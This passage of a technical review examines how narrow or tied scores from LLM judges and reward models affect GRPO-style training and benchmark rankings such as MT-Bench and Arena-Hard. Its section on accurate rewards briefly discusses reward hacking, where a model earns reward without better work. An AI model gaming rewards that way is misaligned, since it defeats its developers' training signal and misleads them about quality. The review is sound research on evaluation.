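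If these stray points are random, they push the model in different directions on different prompts and largely cancel out, but they make training slower and noisier. If the judge gives them for something irrelevant, such as length, they add up, and the model learns to write longer answers. These effects follow from the formula, but Landesberg's study included no training experiments to measure how much they matter in practice.

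### An accurate reward that teaches slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a narrow spread of rewards can slow training. The paper studies reward models, which are trained to output a score directly, usually with decimals, so exact ties are rare. It measures spread as reward variance, the variance of the rewards for answers that the model in training is likely to write.

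They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The result holds no matter how accurately the reward model ranks answers, and it applies to true quality as well as to the reward. The proof assumes exact calculations and very small training steps, and it does not include GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

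To test the idea, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as a stand-in for true quality. One of the rewards was a compressed version of ArmoRM's scores that kept the answers in the same order. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them. The table shows four of the seven rewards, with accuracy measured on pairs of the model's own answers.

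| Reward | Accuracy | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on Pythia's own answers | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Reward model trained on other models' answers | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM's own scores | 100% | 0.256 |
| Compressed scores in the right order | 100% | 0.111 |

True quality rose much more slowly in training with the compressed scores than with less accurate reward models. Even with ArmoRM's own scores, it rose more slowly at first than with one of the reward models trained to imitate them. After the first pass through the data, the gain in true quality correlated at .83 with reward variance and −.28 with accuracy, though these correlations come from only a handful of reward models.

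Accuracy still mattered over a longer run. With the inaccurate reward models, true quality stopped rising sooner and sometimes fell. This is known as reward hacking, where the model being trained learns to earn reward without doing better work. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in reward but not the largest increase in true quality, because it was inaccurate. Among the first set of reward models, a measure that combined variance and accuracy had a correlation of .94 with the gain in true quality, and predicted it better than either alone.

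The experiment measured how compression affects training, but it did not test a judge that gives whole-number scores. The compressed scores in the experiment kept the full ranking, while a language model judge giving whole-number scores with the same narrow spread would also lose part of the ranking to ties.

By contrast, score compression does not by itself harm best-of-n selection. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, however small the gaps between its scores.

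### Dropping groups with equal rewards

Groups with equal rewards also occur without a judge. *DAPO* (Qiying Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics with a rule that gave 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. As the model improved, it solved more problems in all 16 attempts, and those problems stopped contributing to training.

Their remedy, called dynamic sampling, discards every group in which all the answers are right or all are wrong, and keeps drawing new problems until the batch is full. When the researchers added it as the last of five changes to ordinary GRPO, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 42% to 50%. Although the model had to write more answers, it needed fewer training steps to reach the same performance.

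The benefit may not last. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that after accuracy peaked at around step 75, training with dynamic sampling improved less than training without it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that dynamic sampling discards mostly the hardest and easiest problems. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, all attempts fail in 72% of groups of 16, so training rarely uses the problem even though a correct attempt would be especially informative. *Reinforce-Ada* instead has the model attempt hard problems more times.

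Discarding groups with equal rewards is riskier when the rewards come from a language model judge. Under *DAPO*'s rule, equal rewards mean that the answers were all right or all wrong. Eight 7s from a judge might mean that the answers are equally good, or that the judge's scores have collapsed and hidden differences the model could have learned from. Discarding also fails to remove groups in which the judge gave an answer an extra point by chance. In the earlier example with equally good answers, it removes the harmless 66% of groups, and 83% of the remaining groups contain exactly one 8. These risks are inferences from the arithmetic, since *DAPO* did not use a judge.

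A judge can also distinguish between attempts that a simple rule scores equally. *ARBOR* (2026) trained models to answer questions by searching for information, with a reward for how well the final answer matched the correct one. Adding a judge's rubric scores for the search process created differences in reward within 32% to 42% of the groups of attempts whose rewards had all been equal. It reduced the number of equal-reward groups by 54% to 61% where every attempt had failed, and by 18% to 31% where every attempt had succeeded. These figures don't show whether the better attempts got the higher rewards.

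### Small gaps magnified by normalization

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) reports a problem similar to the second GRPO case in training the image model FLUX.1-dev with two reward models that score one image at a time. The eight images for each prompt were often similar and got nearly identical scores. Dividing the trivial differences in score by their tiny standard deviation turned them into large advantages, which the paper calls an "illusory advantage".

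The scores kept rising during training while the images got worse. Training with UnifiedReward made the images unnaturally dark, while training with HPSv2 oversaturated the colours, and quality collapsed around step 160. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered and its problems appeared sooner, as the explanation predicts. But two reward models are too few to show that tighter clustering caused the earlier problems, and the models also gave high scores to different flaws.

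The proposed solution compares every pair of images in the group and uses each image's win rate, the share of the other images it beats, as its reward. To separate the effect of win rates from that of a different reward model, the researchers also turned UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. The table shows how well the images followed their prompts on the researchers' own benchmark, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

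| Training reward | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 |
| Win rates from a model that compares images | 69.46 |

Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that switching from scores to win rates is the key to stable training. The switch greatly reduced the drift towards dark images, but it accounts for only 0.70 of the 5.84 points that separate the last row from UnifiedReward's scores. The other 5.14 came with the new reward model, which may judge images better for reasons unrelated to clustering.

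The arithmetic also suggests that win rates have a limited effect. If eight images score 3.001, 3.002 and so on up to 3.008, the best one has an advantage of 1.53. Converting the scores to win rates spaces the images evenly from 0 to 1 and leaves that advantage unchanged, because GRPO divides the win rates by their standard deviation too. Win rates make a difference when one score lies far from the rest, since they ignore the size of the gap. They make no difference when a judge gives seven 7s and one 8. The 8 has a win rate of 1 and the 7s have win rates of 0, so the 8 has an advantage of 2.65 with either scores or win rates.

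Pairwise comparisons lengthened the reward step from 3 seconds to 7 for groups of eight and from 5 seconds to 22 for groups of sixteen. The method tolerated some mistakes. When the researchers reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the benchmark score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92.

### Adding up several scores

Adding up several scores for the same answer also gives finer rewards. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a judge, DeepSeek-GRM, that writes its own grading principles, critiques the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. Each run can produce different principles. The sum of an answer's scores over 32 runs can take any of 289 values from 32 to 320, so ties become much less likely.

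The table shows average accuracy on four sets of reward model tests. The selected runs are the half that a second model, trained to recognize sound judgments, rated highest.

| Number of runs | Sum of all runs | Sum of the selected runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.9% | – |
| 8 | 70.6% | 72.0% |
| 32 | 71.0% | 72.8% |

Most of the improvement in the first column makes up for the randomness of sampling. A single run with greedy decoding reached 69.9%, only 1.1 points below the result of 32 sampled runs. An ordinary judge built on the same base model gained even less from eight runs, rising from 67.0% to 67.6%. Repeated scoring apparently helps more when the judge considers different things each time.

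Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether the judge picked the better answer, but they left its use in reinforcement learning to future work. Finer rewards would leave fewer groups of answers without a training signal, but GRPO would also magnify a gap of one point in 320 if the other sums in the group were equal. Whether finer scores improve training therefore depends on how often the small gaps rank answers correctly.

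### Rubric rewards that stop separating answers

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers increasingly base rewards on a rubric with several criteria for each prompt. These rewards can become more alike during training as the model learns to meet the criteria. Chen, Jiang and colleagues measured this in October 2026 in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*. They trained Qwen3-8B to alternate between answering prompts and writing rubrics, and checked the rewards on the same 100 prompts as training progressed.

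| Training step | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which all rewards were equal | 32% | 27% | 27% | 29% | 44% |

Between steps 500 and 1,000, the model's average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0. The lack of differences in reward may have contributed, but the model may also have been close to its limit.

When a group of answers all receive equal rewards, the rubric may be too weak or the answers may be nearly identical. Chen, Jiang and colleagues separate the two cases by measuring how much the answers differ in wording and meaning. Training skips groups of similar answers and uses varied groups to practice writing better rubrics. This method outperformed fixed alternation on all eight tasks tested, but it changed several things at once, so the result does not isolate the effect of restoring the spread in rewards.

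The method labels one answer better and another worse, and rewards new rubrics for separating them in that direction. When the rewards are exactly equal, a fixed rule assigns these labels, so the new rubric may end up favouring the wrong answer. Answers can also vary a great deal without differing in quality.

*RuACT* (November 2026) keeps criteria that no longer separate the answers and adds more detailed ones. For example, if all eight answers pass "cites a source", a model might propose "the source supports the claim". If three answers pass the new criterion and five fail, it restores a difference between them. The method keeps only new criteria that some answers pass and others fail, up to three for each old one. The old criterion and the new ones share the old one's original weight, so the extra detail does not make that part of the rubric count for more. The pass-and-fail test guarantees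 a spread of rewards but does not check that the passing answers are better.

A different approach gets more information from the existing criteria. Most rubric rewards add up the points for the criteria an answer passes, so two answers that pass different criteria tie if their points are equal. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead fit a model like those used for human raters, in which each criterion has its own difficulty and its own discrimination, which is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. In such a model, passing a criterion with higher discrimination counts for more. If two criteria have discriminations of 2 and 1, an answer that passes only the first ranks above one that passes only the second.

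Yazdani and colleagues update these estimates as the model's answers change during training. Across four sets of medical, scientific and general tasks, Qwen3.5-4B scored 1.7 points higher when trained with this method than with GRPO. The final scores also came from rubric criteria, so they may miss some of the same flaws as the reward.

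## Effects on benchmark rankings

A benchmark averages each model's scores over many prompts before ranking the models. A judge that gives most answers the same score can therefore still rank the models correctly, and one kind of score compression does not change the ranking.

### Compression that leaves a ranking alone

If a judge replaces every score s with a + bs, where b is positive, models ranked by average score stay in the same order. For example, under the rule 5 + 0.25s, a 4 becomes a 6 and an 8 becomes a 7. Two models that averaged 6.0 and 6.4 would then average 6.5 and 6.6.

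The squeeze also doesn't change the statistical significance of the gap between the two models. Significance depends on the gap divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the prompt-by-prompt differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. If that standard deviation is 2.0 across 400 prompts, the standard error is 2.0 / 20 = 0.1, and the original gap of 0.4 is four standard errors. The squeeze divides both the gap and the standard error by four, to 0.1 and 0.025, so the ratio is still four.

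A measure of how well a benchmark separates models should compare the gaps between their scores with the noise in those scores. The discriminability score in *Benchmark^2* (2026) leaves out noise. It divides the standard deviation of the models' scores by their mean, then multiplies the result by the square root of the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.02. Compressing the scores towards their mean lowers this result, even if noise shrinks in proportion and the models remain as easy to separate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) compares the range of the top models' scores with the uncertainty of the evaluation. Linear compression shrinks both by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

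### Four ways compression does harm

Some noise, such as the error from rounding to whole points, stays the same size when the differences in quality shrink. Making a gap equal to two standard errors takes (2 × standard deviation / gap)² prompts. With a standard deviation of 2.0, a gap of 0.4 needs 100 prompts and a gap of 0.2 needs 400. The increase is smaller if part of the variation shrinks too. Suppose the 2.0 combines real differences between answers, with a standard deviation of 1.6, and judge noise of 1.2. Halving only the real differences lowers the total to 1.44, so a gap of 0.2 needs 208 prompts.

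A ceiling squeezes strong models together. The judge below adds two points to every deserved score but cannot go above 10.

| Model | Deserved scores | Average | Judge's scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5.50 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7.50 |
| Middling | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 7.50 | 8, 9, 10, 10 | 9.25 |
| Strong | 8, 9, 9, 10 | 9.00 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10.00 |
| Strongest | 9, 10, 10, 10 | 9.75 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10.00 |

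More prompts of the same difficulty would not separate the top two models, because all their answers get a 10.

Compression can also reverse an order if it is stronger on some topics than on others. Here the judge scores writing correctly but moves every mathematics score halfway towards 6:

| | Writing | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, deserved | 8 | 5 | 6.50 |
| Model B, deserved | 6 | 8 | 7.00 |
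| Model A, judged | 8 | 5.5 | 6.75 |
| Model B, judged | 6 | 7 | 6.50 |

Model B is better overall because of its mathematics, and the judge has halved that advantage. Real judges compress scores unevenly too, as Sunkavalli's judge compressed them on some essay sets but not others. A judge can also reverse the ranking by compressing one model's scores more than another's. If it moves one model's scores halfway towards 5, an average of 8 drops to 6.5, below a rival's unchanged 7.

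Averaging several judges' raw scores gives the least weight to the judge whose scores vary least. For example, if judge 1's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across the models on a leaderboard and the other two judges' scores have standard deviations of 0.5, judge 1 has more influence on the ranking than either of the others.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
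| Model A | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.67 |
| Model B | 6 | 8 | 8 | 7.33 |

Each judge separates the models by one of its own standard deviations, and two of the three favour model B, but model A still has the higher average score. Giving less weight to judges with a narrow spread of scores would make sense if they were less accurate. A narrow spread alone does not show lower accuracy, because compressing scores linearly does not make the ranking any worse.

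### MT-Bench and Arena-Hard

The best-known case of crowding is MT-Bench, a 2023 chatbot test in which GPT-4 graded answers from 1 to 10. By early 2024, strong models had bunched near the top of the scale. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) introduced Arena-Hard as a replacement, along with separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. They computed the intervals by resampling the judgments 100 times and recalculating every model's score each time.

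The table shows results for 20 models, which form 190 pairs. AlpacaEval 2.0 is another benchmark that compares each answer with a baseline model's.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Rank correlation with human votes | .90 | .92 | .93 |
| Prompts per model | 160 | 800 | 500 |

MT-Bench ordered the models almost as well as the others did, but it could confidently separate only 43 of the 190 pairs. The ceiling on its scores is one of several possible reasons. Arena-Hard uses each prompt twice, with the order of the answers swapped, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. If the judgments were independent, sample size alone would make its confidence intervals about 2.5 times narrower than MT-Bench's. Arena-Hard also used harder prompts and replaced the ten-point scale with a comparison against GPT-4 that has five possible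 verdicts.

One experiment tested the effect of prompt choice by comparing 250 prompts that the researchers' method selected from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, with 250 chosen at random. With the same judge, the selected prompts separated 86.7% of model pairs, and the random prompts separated 75.6%.

A judge can separate models clearly and still rank them wrongly. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the post that launched Arena-Hard, reports a test with Claude 3 Opus as the judge in place of GPT-4 Turbo. Claude rarely called one answer "significantly better" than another, a form of compression in pairwise verdicts. Separability fell only from 87.4% to 83.7%, but agreement with the human ranking fell from 89.1% to 66.7%. The open model Yi-34B scored 14.8 points below the June 2023 version of GPT-4 when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, and 16.0 points above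 it when Claude was.

Scores have crowded together again as models have improved. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that differences between ten current frontier models accounted for 2.8% of the variation in scores on MT-Bench and 15.7% on Arena-Hard. If all the other variation were random and averaged out over prompts, reaching a reliability of .8 would take about 139 prompts on MT-Bench and 22 on Arena-Hard.

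Scores for summaries cluster even closer to the maximum. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) used a judge modelled on *G-EVAL* to compare five models on three public benchmarks, with scores from 1 to 10. The widest spread among the models was 0.412 points, and every model averaged at least 9.972 for avoiding invented content (hallucination). If the judge gave whole-number scores, at least 97% of the summaries must have received a 10 for this. Some of these high scores may be deserved, since recent models may seldom invent facts in summaries, but the hallucination score is useless for choosing between the models.

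### Stable averages from unstable verdicts

A benchmark's average score can also stay steady while individual verdicts change from run to run. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare GPT-4.1 mini's answers with o3-mini's on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. Three runs with the same setup on the same day scored GPT-4.1 mini at 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but between two runs, on average, 21.2% of prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss.

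The average barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts whose results changed between the first two runs, 56 moved in GPT-4.1 mini's favour and 49 against it. The small remaining difference still affected the model's rank, because several other models scored within about two points of it. Under Arena-Hard's own scoring method, it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 in the three runs.

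*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is a more basic problem that rankings like these don't show. The study had four judges rate Arena-Hard answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then give an overall verdict. If the judges followed the rubric, the five ratings should largely predict the verdict. The table shows how much of the variation in verdicts the ratings left unexplained.

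| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

After the researchers converted the verdicts to Elo-style ratings, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the variation. They concluded that the conversion hides the uncertainty.

Averaging alone could produce much of this jump. If real differences between models make up 10% of the variance in single verdicts and the rest is random, averaging over 500 prompts divides the random part by 500, and real differences then make up 98% of the variance. This is a legitimate gain in precision. The conversion hides a fault only if the unexplained part is systematic, for example because the judge rewards something outside the rubric. The percentages don't show whether that part is random or systematic.

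Feuer and colleagues also found that the judges' rankings of models were almost the same from one criterion to another for most criteria, with correlations often above .93. They interpret this as the judges failing to tell the criteria apart. The correlations could also be partly real, because a model that is more often correct may also write more complete answers.

### How rating systems count a tie

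Many leaderboards turn pairwise verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If models A and B have ratings r_A and r_B, A's expected result is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K(y − E), where y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and ½ for a tie, and K sets the step size. If A has 1,600 points and B has 1,400, E is .76. With K = 32, A gains 7.7 points for a win and loses 8.3 for a tie. Under Elo, a tie therefore counts as evidence that the two models are closer than their ratings suggest.

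The Bradley–Terry model fits all the comparisons at once. Leaderboards usually count a tie as half a win for each side, so ties shrink the ratings gap. Throughout the table, A wins three times as often as B.

| A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share, with ties as half | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0% | 25% | 75% | 191 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 70% | 147 |
| 30% | 60% | 10% | 60% | 70 |

The ranking stays the same if ties shrink every gap between models to the same degree, but it may change if some models tie more often than others. Suppose model C wins 36% of its comparisons with a baseline, ties 60% and loses 4%. Counting each tie as half a win, C's share is 66%, which is lower than the 70% share of the model in the second row. If ties are excluded, C wins 90% of its comparisons and the other model wins 75%, so C ranks higher.

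*Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a tie means that two models are equal. The study used about 160,000 human votes from three arenas for text, search and image models, where 30% to 40% of votes were ties. The researchers went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. In one version, they left the ratings unchanged after a tie but still counted ties when measuring prediction accuracy.

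Ignoring ties made the rating systems' predictions slightly more accurate. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2, and 0.5% for TrueSkill. For Elo on the search arena, ignoring ties raised accuracy from 43.9% to 45.0%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not help.

Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 of the text prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference, except that ties were 4% to 11% less likely in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps.

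This supports the view that many ties come from easy questions. But the weak link between ties and ratings is less surprising than it looks, because in the Rao–Kupper model with κ = 2, equally strong models tie 33% of the time and models 100 points apart still tie 31% of the time. A tie can therefore be only weak evidence that two models are equally strong. The votes also came from people, whereas a model judge's ties can come from position bias, which is unrelated to the question or the models being compared.

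### Does correcting the scores change the ranking?

In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) tested a correction on 55 models that already had ratings from human votes. Eight open judges each scored about 25,000 pairs of answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria. The usual method records only which answer has the higher average, so a win by 9 to 8 counts as much as one by 8 to 2.

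This method ordered the models well, with correlations of .87 to .98 with the human ranking, but its ratings were wrong by an average of 45.9 points. It rated strong models too high and weak ones too low. The method counted even a small lead in the judges' scores as a full win, which turned narrow gaps in the scores into wide gaps in the ratings. Two models from the top quarter typically differed by only 0.61 points on the judge's scale.

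The correction replaces the win with a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−βs)), where s is the score gap. Kargi and Salinas fitted β to human votes on other models. With β = 0.5, a one-point lead counts as .62 of a win and a six-point lead as .95. The average error fell to 17.9 points, but the correlation with the human ranking changed by at most .012. *JudgeArena* (2026) also found that using the size of the score gap brought ratings closer to human ones.

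When Sunkavalli corrected for severity in a ranking of the judges themselves, several neighbours swapped places, but no swap was larger than those produced by random corrections. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating the steps of a scale as equal can reverse an apparent effect, and that more data cannot fix this. The writing and mathematics example shows how such a reversal could happen, but in these tests the corrections mostly changed the distances between models.

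### Weighing the remedies

Standardizing within each judge subtracts the judge's average from each score and divides the result by the judge's standard deviation. In the three-judge example, this corrects the unequal weights, and model B would then win. Standardizing cannot change a ranking from a single judge, because it is a linear rule, and it does not correct ceiling effects. It can also make a ranking worse by giving a collapsed judge whose few score differences are random as much weight as a good judge.

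Standardizing judges' scores helps only partly in practice. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, five open judges disagreed 2.92 times as much across model families as within them. Standardizing lowered the ratio to 2.17, so differences in how the judges used the scale explained only part of the disagreement.

*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, instead takes the median score from panels of three judges, so that one unusually strict or lenient judge cannot move the result far. In the three-judge example, the median also favours model B. But if one judge is always the harshest and another always the most generous, the median is always the third judge's score.

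Pairwise designs remove the numerical scale, but a baseline that is too weak can create a new ceiling. Suppose two models beat a weak baseline on 96% and 98% of 500 prompts. Their ratings differ by 124 points, but the two-point gap in win rates is only about 1.9 standard errors. Against a baseline as good as the weaker model, the same rating gap would give win rates of 50% and 67%, a difference of about 5.6 standard errors. Comparing each model with several opponents, as Kargi and Salinas do, reduces the dependence on any one baseline.

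A judge may also be poor at comparing texts. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Sheng (2025) had Google's Gemini assess 246 articles from three leading journals. Gemini's grades distinguished poorly between the articles, and the paper describes ranking by pairwise comparison as only "faintly scalable". However, all the articles had passed peer review at these journals, so they may have differed little in quality.

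Harder prompts help when most models do well on the existing ones, but the best prompts are those that some models answer well and others do not. A question that k of 12 models answer correctly separates k(12 − k) of the 66 pairs of models, which is 36 pairs when six models succeed, 11 when eleven do, and none when all succeed or all fail. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation and found that a third of the questions accounted for 68.9% of these separations. Answers to harder prompts can also be harder to grade, so the gain depends on whether the judge can still grade them accurately.

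Confidence intervals show which gaps between models are too small to trust. Arena, which grew out of Chatbot Arena, now publishes each model's rank with the best and worst positions that the intervals allow. But ordinary intervals account only for the choice of prompts and noise in the verdicts, not the choice of judge. Kargi and Salinas point out that on Arena-Hard's leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 won 79.0% of comparisons with one judge and 49.1% with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The published margins of error were only 2 and 2.5 points.

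Kargi and Salinas built intervals from each judge's errors on models with known human ratings. With their corrected scores, the typical 90% interval was 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge. A gap of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, so these intervals are still too wide to separate many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

Tie rates can reveal changes in a judge that the average score obscures. When Yorke asked the judge, GPT-4.1, for a verdict without reasoning, and dropped the instructions to write its own answer and look for errors, GPT-4.1 mini's score fell by 4.1 points. The score alone would not show that 31.4% of prompts had become ties, while only 4.0% had switched from one winner to the other. The overall tie rate rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. The proportion of verdicts that changed between runs fell from 21.2% to 5.6%, so anyone choosing a setup for consistency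 alone would have picked the one that distinguished between fewer answers.
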